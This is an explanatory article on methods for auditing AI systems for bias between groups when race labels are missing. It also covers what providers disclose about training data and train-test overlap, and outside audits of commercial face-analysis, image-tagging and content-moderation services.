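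The symbol ∝ means that the results for all groups still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. For example, suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. A certain area is home to 1% of all group A members and 3% of all group B members. Multiplying gives 0.6% for A and 1.2% for B, so after scaling, a person with that surname in that area has a one-third chance of belonging to A and a two-thirds chance of belonging to B.

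The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in a $98 million case against a large car lender. The case was controversial, partly because studies had found that the method tended to exaggerate gaps between groups when tested on mortgage data, where applicants' real race is known.

### Why the likeliest group can give the wrong gap

Chen and colleagues showed how the exaggeration can arise with an example of a lender that serves two neighbourhoods.

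| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Richer neighbourhood | 70 applicants, 70% approved | 30 applicants, 80% approved |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 30 applicants, 20% approved | 70 applicants, 30% approved |

The lender approves 55 of the 100 applicants in group A and 45 of the 100 in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. An auditor who knows only the applicants' addresses might assign each applicant to the most likely group, counting everyone in the richer neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poorer one as B. The auditor would then calculate approval rates of 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points.

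Both kinds of labelling mistake the auditor makes widen the gap, rather than cancelling out as random mistakes might. The group B applicants mislabelled as A live in the richer neighbourhood, and most of them got their loans, while the group A applicants mislabelled as B live in the poorer one, and most of them didn't.

Some auditors label only people whose group they can infer with high confidence, and leave out the rest. Chen and colleagues inferred race from location alone in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, and compared the result with the race applicants had reported. Requiring 90% confidence excluded 63% of applicants and exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones more than a 50% cutoff did. The higher cutoff keeps only people in areas where nearly everyone belongs to one group, and these people are not typical of that group.

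Another method counts each person partly in each group. Everyone in the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a group A member and 0.3 of a group B member, and the weights are reversed in the poorer one. This gives approval rates of 59.2% and 40.8%, a gap of 18.4 points. That is much closer to the true gap of 10 but still too high, because the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood and the weights do not capture this. If the lender favoured group A within each neighbourhood, the estimate would be too low. On the mortgage data, the method did underestimate the gaps. It therefore tends to underestimate bias when a lender treats members of a disadvantaged group worse than their neighbours.

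The weighted estimate is correct when outcomes do not depend on group membership among cases that share the information used to infer membership. An AI service's scores meet this condition automatically if the auditor infers membership from all of the service's inputs, because the scores depend only on those inputs. But the auditor would then need, for example, accurate probabilities of race given the full text of a comment, which are much harder to obtain than probabilities based on a surname. Even then, the condition may fail for the final outcome if moderators with other information can overrule the service.

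### Reporting a range instead of one number

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, argue that an auditor without group labels should usually not report a single number for the gap between groups. The auditor has one dataset with outcomes and addresses and another, such as the census, with addresses and race. Unless the address fully determines either the outcome or race, several different gaps fit both datasets equally well, and adding more records of the same kind will never show which is right.

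The auditor can still work out the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data. In the example above, the richer neighbourhood had 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the lender approved 73 of them. Between 43 and 70 of those approved were in group A, since at most 30 could have been in group B. In the poorer neighbourhood, where 30 applicants belonged to group A, the lender approved 27 people, of whom between none and all 27 were in group A.

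Group A therefore received between 43 and 97 of the 100 loans, and group B received the rest. Since each group has 100 applicants, the gap could be anything from 14 points in favour of group B to 94 points in favour of group A.

That range is too wide to show which group did better. But Chen and colleagues also describe a second lender in the same two neighbourhoods that gives a different result. This lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and no one in the poorer one.

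| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 10 points | 40 points |
| Gap using the likeliest group | 46 points | 100 points |
| Gap using weights | 18.4 points | 40 points |
| Possible range | −14 to 94 points | exactly 40 points |

For the second lender, the address completely determines the outcome, so only one gap fits the data. The likeliest-group method still gives a gap of 100 points, which the auditor's data rule out.

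Ranges calculated from real data can also be wide or narrow. Kallus and colleagues applied the method to 14,903 mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both to infer race. Every range contained the true gap but also included zero, and adding income to county barely narrowed the ranges. They then tested a formula for choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, on data from 4,891 patients. Genetic information predicted both race and dose much better, well enough to show that the formula was less likely to recommend a high dose to patients who needed one if they were Asian.

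The ranges depend on the second dataset describing the people the model is used on. Census figures give the racial mix of everyone in a neighbourhood, but the residents who apply for loans or comment on news stories may have a different mix. The method requires that people with the same address have the same probability of belonging to each group in both datasets. If they don't, the true gap may lie outside the range.

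A small sample with true labels can help. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) calculate two estimates for the whole dataset from inferred probabilities. One is the weighted estimate. For the other, they fit a straight line relating outcomes to each person's probability of being in group A and take the difference between its values at 0% and 100%.

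Elzayn and colleagues proved that the true gap lies between these estimates if two conditions hold on average. People in group A must do better than others with the same inferred probability of being in A, and people with a higher probability must do better than others in their own group. The result also holds if both patterns are reversed. The auditor can check the conditions on the labelled sample. The first lender doesn't meet them, because it favours group B within each neighbourhood. Its two estimates are 18.4 and 115 points, both above the true gap of 10. On US voter data, the method gave ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than earlier methods did.

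### Privacy

One objection is that checking for racial bias may require someone to collect or infer the race of people who never agreed to it. An inference can be wrong, and even a correct one can be dangerous if it leaks or someone uses it to discriminate. Kallus and colleagues note that patients are often reluctant to state their race because they fear discrimination. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) want customers to disclose information about their users, but they warn in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that transparency can do harm if it reveals sensitive information.

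Not recording race doesn't prevent unequal outcomes. The second lender could run its whole policy without knowing anyone's race, yet it has a 40-point gap. Rules can also limit how organisations use data on race. In US lending, for example, regulators could use inferred race to look for discrimination, but lenders could not use it to decide who got a loan.

An auditor may also need less personal data than the objection assumes. To calculate the range for the first lender, the auditor needed only each neighbourhood's racial mix and its numbers of applicants and approvals. The lender did not have to label anyone by race or hand over names, though totals for very small areas could still reveal something about individuals.

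*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses another approach, quantification, which estimates how many members of a set belong to a group rather than deciding which ones do. Suppose a site removes 10% of its comments, and an auditor estimates that group A wrote 30% of the removed comments and 20% of the rest. Group A's removed comments then make up 3% of all comments and its remaining comments make up 18%, so the site removed 3 of every 21 comments from group A (14.3%). It removed 7 of every 79 comments from everyone else (8.9%). The auditor can calculate this gap of 5.4 points without a reliable label for any single commenter, but errors in the two estimated shares would carry through to it.

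Customers can also ask people to volunteer the information. Elzayn and colleagues report that Meta began doing this through surveys. To settle a lawsuit by the US housing department, Meta had agreed in 2022 to build a system to measure and reduce racial disparities in its advertising. The people most worried about discrimination may be the least willing to answer, which would make the labelled sample unrepresentative. Customers can partly check for this because they have outcomes for everyone. If a site removes 5% of the comments by people who answered and 12% of those by people who didn't, the survey has probably missed many of the people an auditor most needs to know about.

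## What providers disclose about training data and testing

An auditor who doesn't know what data a model learned from or how the provider tested it may misread the cause of a gap between groups, or miss the gap, even with good records from the customer.

### Which groups the examples cover

If a moderation service is trained on many harmless comments about a group but few examples of abuse aimed at it, the service may give low abuse scores to almost everything about that group. An auditor who tests it with harmless sentences will find few false positives and may conclude that it treats the group well, even though it lets abuse through. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that this explains some of their results for Latino and Asian people, but they could not check this without the training data.

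The opposite imbalance is also common. In HateXplain, a public collection of social media posts, annotators labelled as toxic 97% of the sentences that used a neutral term for Muslims. A model trained on such posts could learn to treat the term itself as a sign of hate. Training data can also come from too few people. Hartmann and colleagues cite a research dataset in which one author wrote 90% of the racist tweets, so a model could do well on it by recognising that person's style.

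An auditor who had counts of toxic and harmless examples for each group would know where to test hardest. Public test data can't fully make up for missing counts because it often has gaps too. Hartmann and colleagues' sample from Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, had 6,170 comments about women but only 130 about Latino people. Half of the 130 were harmless, so wrongly flagging one of them raises the group's false positive rate by 1.5 percentage points.

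### Who labelled the examples

People decide which training examples count as toxic, and they disagree. Suppose a provider and an auditor each have people label the same 100 comments written in a dialect. The auditor's labellers speak the dialect and judge 10 of the comments toxic. The provider's labellers don't speak it and judge 30 toxic, including those 10. A model that reproduces the provider's labels perfectly will flag all 30. The provider will measure a false positive rate of zero, and the auditor will measure 22% (20 of 90).

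An auditor who doesn't know how the provider labelled its data could wrongly conclude that the model learned badly and needs more examples, when the fault is in the labels. More examples labelled the same way would reinforce the problem. The provider needs different labellers or clearer instructions, and its own tests won't reveal the problem if they use the same labels.

The auditor's labels can be wrong too. When Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of texts labelled harmless that Perspective had flagged, they judged 13% of them hateful. Perspective's scores may also reasonably differ from a test set's hate speech labels, because they estimate how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic.

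### Test items in the training data

A model can answer a test item from memory if the item was in its training data, a problem called train-test overlap. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways it arises. Developers collect text from the web, where many test sets are public. Test sets often reuse already public material, such as Wikipedia articles. Providers may also store testers' inputs and train later models on them, so an auditor can spoil an audit set by using it. The effect can be large. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved all ten coding problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

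Overlap between training and test data can make a biased service look fair. BBQ, a widely used bias test, includes questions that can't be answered from the short story provided, such as which of two people did something wrong. The correct answer to these questions is always a neutral one such as "Unknown". *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used some of BBQ's gender questions to train models and kept the others for testing. A provider that trained on all of BBQ without saying so would get excellent results. An auditor could conclude that the model doesn't stereotype people, when it may have learned only to answer questions of this kind.

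Overlap between training data and test items can also create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose a model is right on 95% of items in its training data and 75% of new ones, for both groups A and B. If the training data included half of the test items about group A and a tenth of those about group B, the model will score 85% for A and 77% for B. The auditor would report an 8-point gap that comes entirely from the choice of test items.

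Perspective's training data may overlap with the data used to test it. Jigsaw reported AUC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues also measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on three other datasets. They raise the possibility that test items had leaked into the training data. But Amazon's service also scored 0.97 on Civil Comments. Both companies may have trained on this public dataset, or its comments may be easier to classify, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

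Zhang and colleagues review several ways for outsiders to look for overlap between test items and a language model's training data. A tester can give the model the start of a test item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Other methods check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to an item's wording, or higher probability to the items in their published order than in other orders. These checks can miss items that appeared only rarely in training, and a developer can train a model not to reveal what it memorised. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) reports that a predictability check on four bias datasets found nothing suspicious, but also states that no such check can guarantee a clean result. The predictability check also needs the model's word probabilities, which a moderation service that returns only category scores does not provide.

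Rewording the test items requires no special access. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reworded science questions for two small language models and found that their accuracy fell. The drop could mean that the models had memorised the original questions or that they are sensitive to wording in general. An auditor can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing new items, although these may end up in training data once the provider has received them.

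### Documents meant to fill the gap

Researchers have designed several standard documents for disclosing training data and testing. Datasheets and data statements describe a dataset, including where it came from and how people collected it. Model cards, which date from 2019, summarise a trained model's intended uses, test results and limitations. IBM's FactSheets cover a whole AI system, including its risks and compliance. Cloud companies have their own formats, such as Amazon's AI Service Cards and Microsoft's Transparency Notes, which mainly help customers judge where a service is suitable.

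A thorough datasheet could answer the questions about groups and labellers, and a model card could report error rates for each group. But *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing of generative models, points out that none of the earlier formats focuses on the test procedure. Many documents also leave out information that their format is meant to include. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a large survey of model cards, which found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

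Hartmann and colleagues used the headings of a model card to compare what five moderation services disclosed at the time of their 2024 tests.

| Service | Model type | Model version | Model date | API version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Fine-tuned language model | PaLM 2 | 28 August 2023 | v2 |
| OpenAI | "Proprietary moderation model" | Not stated | 1 March 2023 | text-moderation-001 |
| Amazon | "Proprietary NLP model" | Not stated | Not stated | 2017-11-27 |
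| Microsoft | "Proprietary NLP model" | Not stated | Not stated | v1.0 |
| Perspective | Multilingual, based on BERT | Not stated | Not stated | v1alpha1 |

These entries come from the paper's appendix. A shorter table earlier in the paper lists several of them under the wrong company, including Google's PaLM 2 under OpenAI. The API version identifies the interface, not the model, so Amazon's 2017 date doesn't show when Amazon trained its model. "Proprietary NLP model" means only that the company owns a model that processes language.

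Google and Perspective named the kind of model they used, but their documents differed in most other respects.

| What an auditor needs | Google | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in the training data | Not stated | Discusses where the data came from, but does not fully disclose the datasets |
| Who labelled the examples | Not stated | Not stated |
| What the labels mean | Defines its categories without further explanation | Score estimates how likely a reader is to see the attribute in a comment |
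| Test results | None | AUC on held-out data, without a full explanation of that data |
| Which model is running | Name and date | Model family only |
| How to choose a threshold | Leaves it to the customer | Gives guidance |

Perspective's documents were much more useful to a customer choosing a threshold, while Google's were better for identifying the model. An auditor could not use either to find out whether a particular test set was in the training data.

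### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual index, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclosed for their main general-purpose model. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Training data was among the weakest areas. Twelve of the questions cover how a company acquired its data, including its main sources and the instructions it gave to people who produced data. Another five cover the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can examine or recreate it.

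| Company | How it acquired data | What the data contains |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Even a perfect score on these questions would not guarantee that an auditor could see which groups have few examples in the data, because none of the questions covers this directly. IBM's score is useful mainly because it includes a point for giving direct data access to a third party, who could count the examples from each group.

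None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed train-test overlap. A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had found enough information about overlap for 9 of 30 models. Four of these had open training data, and the developers of the other five, including OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, had published their own analysis. The two teams assessed different models by different criteria, so the results don't show that these companies stopped measuring overlap.

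The index's average also fell from 58 in 2024, but this overstates how much disclosure declined. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made others stricter and added companies that disclosed little. Only 7 companies wrote their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Some of the decline was real, since AI21 Labs stopped publishing computing and energy use figures that it had disclosed in 2024. The index scored the companies' main models as of May 2025, and newer models have since replaced many of them.

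A different scale can give almost the opposite result. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the documentation of 50 models and put xAI among the leaders at about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. They gave safety evaluations and critical risks 45% of the total weight, used language models for scoring, and looked at a newer xAI model. An auditor therefore can't infer from a high transparency score that a provider has described its training data. Even public information can be hard to find. Across five leading models and 100 model cards, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, with usage information under 97 of them.

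Models that anyone can download are not necessarily better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. There are exceptions outside that group, such as a model from a Swiss public consortium, which released the model's data and training code.

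### Why providers withhold information

Providers have several reasons to keep training data secret. A company that has spent heavily on collecting and cleaning data doesn't want competitors to copy its methods. A list of sources can also help copyright owners sue. Wan and colleagues see current lawsuits as a reason for this secrecy, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Disclosing the results of risk tests can also expose a company to claims from people harmed by those risks.

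Privacy is a serious concern when the data includes users' messages. Hartmann and colleagues add a security concern, that people who know how a moderation filter works may find it easier to evade. An exact list of the words that raise a score would help them do so.

But these reasons apply mostly to the data itself and its sources. An auditor could learn a lot from the number of examples per group, the labelling instructions and the share of a named test set that was in the training data. Publishing these would reveal few individual texts, though very small counts might identify someone and detailed labelling rules might help people evade a filter. Where the data must stay closed, *Position* recommends that developers at least describe its origin, its access restrictions and the uncertainty in their results for each group.

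Some companies also disclose much more than their competitors say is possible. One company declined to take part in the index because it considered such transparency inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses, yet the three top scorers all sell to businesses. IBM's example is only partial evidence, because IBM put the cost of its scored model at about $10 million, and a company with a far more expensive model may have more to lose. Perspective is a closer comparison for moderation services, and Hartmann and colleagues cite its published guidance and test results as evidence that a working filter can be fairly open.

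### Whether full training data would be enough

Raman and colleagues argue that researchers still know too little about how training data and design choices affect fairness once a customer uses a model. Removing offensive material may make a model less useful for fighting discrimination. For example, a model that avoids racist language may be unable to find old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from living in a house.

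Experiments on models with open training data support their doubts. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models of the same size that differed only in their training data. It used two tests that measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, where 50% means no overall preference. Removing Reddit text from the training data brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

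The effect of mixing two data collections was also hard to predict. On one test, models trained on each collection alone scored 60.97% and 61.92%, but a model trained on a mixture with three-quarters of its data from the second scored 63.49%. An auditor who knew both single-collection scores could not have worked out the mixture's score by averaging them.

Models that would have the same datasheet can still score differently on bias tests because of chance in training. Yahia and colleagues tested ten models trained on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting point and other random choices. On one test, the overall scores varied by only 3.94 percentage points, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. That category has fewer than a hundred sentence pairs, so a few changed answers can shift its score a lot.

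The same experiments found that, for two models with open training data, stereotypes that were more common in the training text tended to be stronger in the model. This held for most types of bias. An auditor could use such patterns to decide what to test, even without being able to predict the results. However, the models were small, and the experiments measured which sentences they preferred, which is very different from a decision such as rejecting a job applicant.

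Raman and colleagues want providers to study how their choices affect fairness, or disclose enough for outsiders to do so. They also want providers to reveal which customers use their models and for what purposes, which would show auditors where people may be affected. Uncertainty about how bias passes from data to decisions is a good reason not to rely on training data to predict fairness. It is a weaker reason to withhold labelling rules and the extent of train-test overlap, because auditors need these to interpret a test score regardless.

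## Outside tests of image analysis and content moderation services

Outsiders can test a service without the customer's records or the provider's training data by sending it test inputs and comparing how it handles different groups. Researchers have tested commercial face analysis, image tagging and comment moderation services this way. In one case, the companies they named improved their products within months.

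### How an outside audit works

The auditor picks a task, such as detecting hateful comments, and collects inputs for which the right answer and the group concerned are already known. The auditor then sends every input to the service, saves the outputs, and calculates the error rate for each group.

Suppose an audit set has 100 harmless comments that mention Muslims and 100 that mention Christians. The service flags 20 of the comments about Muslims and 8 of those about Christians. The false positive rates differ by 12 percentage points, but the comments may differ in other ways. For example, more of the comments about Muslims may discuss a war.

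A counterfactual test can check this by changing only the word that identifies the group. The auditor replaces "Muslims" with "Christians" in the same 100 comments and sends them again. If the service now flags 8 instead of 19, the word itself probably caused the gap. If it still flags 19, most of the cause lies elsewhere in the comments. Either way, harmless comments about Muslims disappear more often, so the original gap is worth reporting.

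### Faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial services that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They grouped the faces by gender and by skin type on a dermatological scale. The services' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that Amazon's service was wrong for 8.66% of all faces but 31.37% of darker-skinned women. For Kairos, a face analysis company, the figures were 6.60% and 22.50%.

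Raji and Buolamwini mainly wanted to know whether publicly naming companies had made a difference. Within seven months of *Gender Shades*, all three companies it had named (IBM, Microsoft and Face++) released updates. Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies' error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall.

This is good evidence that an outside audit can get companies to fix a fault. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, lagged well behind the three companies it had named. But we have no earlier measurement of either, so we can't tell how much they had improved over the same period. The follow-up also used the same benchmark of parliamentarians' faces, so some of the improvement may not extend to other kinds of photograph.

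### Image tags

An image tagger describes a photograph in words of its own choosing, so an auditor often has no right answer to compare it with. Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, sent 597 portraits to six commercial taggers. Everyone in the photographs wore the same grey T-shirt and had a neutral pose, which made it easier to attribute differences in the tags to the people themselves. (Microsoft's tagger nevertheless saw a necktie on all three women whom the paper shows as examples.)

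Gender was one thing they could check. They counted a person as tagged male if the tagger used more masculine words than feminine ones, and as tagged female if it used more feminine words.

| Tagger | Women tagged as female | Men tagged as male |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 87% | 23% |
| Clarifai | 41% | 100% |
| Google | 3% | 50% |
| IBM Watson | 40% | 41% |
| Imagga | 0.3% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 4% | 98% |

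Imagga tagged about 180 of the 307 women as men, and Microsoft about 150. Google made almost no mistakes because it gave most people no gender tag, but it recognised the gender of half of the men and hardly any of the women. An auditor who counted only wrong tags, and not missing ones, would therefore call Google's tagger fair. Clarifai and Watson were less likely to get gender right for black people than for Asian people.

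Other tags were matters of opinion. Clarifai used "pretty", "sexy" and "attractive" only for women, while 53 of the 55 people it tagged with "intelligence" were men. Kyriakou and colleagues could not call any one of these tags an error, so they compared how often each group received each kind of tag, and the taggers with one another. Amazon, Microsoft and Watson produced no tags about anyone's looks, so a tagger can evidently work without them.

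A company can also respond to criticism by removing a tag. In 2015, Google Photos labelled a picture of a black software engineer and his friend "gorillas". Google's solution, announced in 2018, involved deleting that tag. This prevents the insult but also stops auditors from finding out whether the model still makes this mistake.

### Five moderation services

*Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) tested the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four struggled with implicit hate, which insults a group without using slurs or threats. *Lost in Moderation*, a larger audit that followed in 2025, added Perspective and covered eight groups: Asian, black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people.

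Hartmann and colleagues used four public datasets for this audit. Civil Comments has long comments, averaging 48 words, and HateXplain has short posts. Both contain mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen, which is partly machine-generated, has sentences that express prejudice indirectly, such as one that ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin.

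Each service returns scores for several categories. The auditors picked the categories that best matched each dataset's definition of hate and used the highest score among them. The table gives the false positive rate (harmless texts flagged) and then the false negative rate (hateful texts missed).

| | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
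| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% / 33.2% | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% |
| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% |

Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On Civil Comments, Google missed 1.8% of the hateful comments but wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones.

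Perspective missed some hateful sentences partly because of the threshold. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, so it usually scored hateful sentences above harmless ones, and a customer could have caught more of the hateful ones by using a lower threshold. Google's AUC was 65.0%, so changing its threshold would have helped much less.

The error rates printed for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen can't be right. Half of the test set is hateful, so a false positive rate of 5.6% and a false negative rate of 33.2% would mean an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. The 2024 audit printed 33.2% and 56.0% for what seems to be the same test, and those don't fit either. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% would fit, so the service probably missed more than half of the hateful sentences rather than a third.

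To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues mainly used a variant called pinned AUC. They mixed each group's texts with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset and calculated the AUC on the mixture. On Civil Comments, Perspective's pinned AUC ranged from 86% for LGBTQIA+ people to 98% for Latino people, and Microsoft's from 58% for black people to 73% for women. Mixing in other texts makes the scores easier to compare across groups, but it also reduces how much errors on one group's texts affect that group's score.

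The ToxiGen sample had 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

### Swapping the words

Differences in error rates might only reflect harder examples for some groups, so the auditors also ran a counterfactual test. They paired 34 words for marginalised groups with words for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". For each sentence they calculated

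difference = score with the dominant group's word − score with the marginalised group's word

A negative result means the service scored the marginalised group's word as more hateful. The paper illustrates this with a harmless sentence, using scores averaged over all the services.

| Sentence | Score | Comparison | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 | −0.06 |
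| Being Jewish is fun | 0.40 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Being LGBTQIA+ is fun | 0.31 | Being straight is fun | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Being black is fun | 0.31 | Being white is fun | 0.33 | +0.02 |
| Being female is fun | 0.16 | Being male is fun | 0.18 | +0.02 |
| Being Latinx is fun | 0.24 | Being white is fun | 0.33 | +0.09 |
| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 | Being white is fun | 0.33 | +0.12 |

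Because one sentence proves little, the audit used 25,738 pairs built from short templates and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain posts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people had the largest penalty, which appeared at every service and in every sample. Most other groups had small penalties, but in most samples the services scored words for Latino people lower than "white". Amazon's penalties for Muslim and Jewish people were the strongest overall, but these penalties disappeared in sentences that were already hateful. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

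The average difference for "gay" was −0.24, compared with −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". A difference of 0.24 can easily decide whether a comment is removed. If a service scores a sentence 0.70 with "gay" and 0.46 with "straight", a site with a removal threshold of 0.6 will remove only the version with "gay". A difference of 0.05 matters only for comments already close to the threshold.

The gaps were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A score can't go above 1, so a group's name can only slightly raise the score of a sentence that is already full of abuse. The test could not reliably measure the gap for disabled people, because the templates did not mention them and HateXplain supplied only 31 pairs.

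### Which words drove the errors

The third experiment used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among the words of a text. It hides words in different combinations and records how the score changes. A word's share is its average effect over every order in which the words could be revealed.

Suppose a service gives "gay wedding" a score of 0.4, "gay" alone 0.5, "wedding" alone 0.1 and a blank text 0.1. Revealing "gay" adds 0.4 if it comes before "wedding" and 0.3 if it comes after, so its share is the average, 0.35. Revealing "wedding" adds nothing if it comes before "gay" and subtracts 0.1 if it comes after, so its share is −0.05. The shares add up to 0.3, the difference between the scores for the full phrase and the blank text.

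The number of word combinations doubles with each word in a text, so a twenty-word text has over a million. Hartmann and colleagues therefore analysed only the texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that the services had got wrong, which still took more than a million queries.

Names of groups often appeared in the false positives. In OpenAI's results on ToxiGen, the five words that contributed most to false positives were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" made hateful sentences less likely to be flagged.

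Two of the auditors also read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and sorted them by cause. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective's. Perspective more often flagged slurs that the writer had not used hatefully (23% of its false positives). Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of each service's misses.

The sorting does not independently confirm the SHAP results, because the two readers used SHAP's highlighted words as a guide. The auditors also analysed only errors, so they could not see how much the services rely on group names when they classify a text correctly. The word swaps are stronger evidence on that point because they included sentences whether or not the service had classified them correctly.

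### A possible cause of Google's false positives

Google's high false positive rates may partly come from how the auditors combined its scores. Its service has sixteen categories, and several are just topics, such as "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Finance". A harmless sentence about a synagogue should score high for religion. If the auditors included that score when they took the maximum across categories, they would have counted a correct answer as a false positive.

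Several results fit this explanation. The words that contributed most to Google's false positives included "mormon", "hindu", "weapon" and "tax", which suggest topics more than hate. The groups with the most false positives on ToxiGen were Jewish and disabled people, whom writers often mention in connection with religion and health. The word swaps also showed no large penalty for Muslims, which puzzled the auditors. A religion score would be high for both "Muslim" and "Christian", so swapping them would change little.

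Hartmann and colleagues report that Google's service flagged too much content under several choices of categories. They made the same point in the 2024 audit but added that they could not entirely rule out a mistake of their own. The Google figures are therefore the least certain in the audit. A customer who looks only at Google's "Toxic" or "Insult" score may see far fewer false positives.

### Time, money and retired services

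The experiments ran from March to August 2024. Perspective accepted one query a second, so a million queries take almost twelve days. The SHAP analysis of Perspective and Microsoft took two weeks of continuous requests.

Perspective and OpenAI were free. Microsoft charged $0.40 per 1,000 calls, Amazon $0.0001 per 100 characters, and Google $0.0005 per 100 characters. Sending all five million queries to Google, at 300 characters each, would have cost $7,500, so the actual bill was probably much smaller. That sum is small for a company but not for many research and civil society groups, and the auditors say cost limited their samples. This is one reason researchers have looked for methods that need fewer queries.

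Some of what the audit tested is no longer available. OpenAI shut down its text-moderation models on October 27, 2025 and now recommends omni-moderation, according to its *Deprecations* page. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the experiments began, and will retire it on March 15, 2027. Amazon still documents its toxicity detection in AWS's *DetectToxicContent*, and Google Cloud still documents text moderation on its *Method* page.

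Existing users can use Perspective until it closes, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the closure, researchers will be able to compare those scores with another service's, but they won't be able to score a new sentence or see how changing a word affects the score.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that the replacement model may have the same kind of fault, counterfactual bias, and describes a remedy. OpenAI filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, to make a hateful example, or an object such as a black blanket, to make a safe one. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier model's accuracy measure for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

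These examples should teach a model that the word "black" is not hateful in itself. They seem less suited to showing it that a friendly sentence about black people is harmless, because in the templates described, the sentences about people are the hateful ones. OpenAI's note gives no error rates by group, so customers can't use it to check whether the penalty for "gay" is gone.

### How far the results apply to a customer

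None of the four datasets comes from a customer's traffic. They are all in English, for example, and services can behave very differently in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. They also note that Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation, so its scores for the longest comments in the audit may reflect only the opening of each comment.

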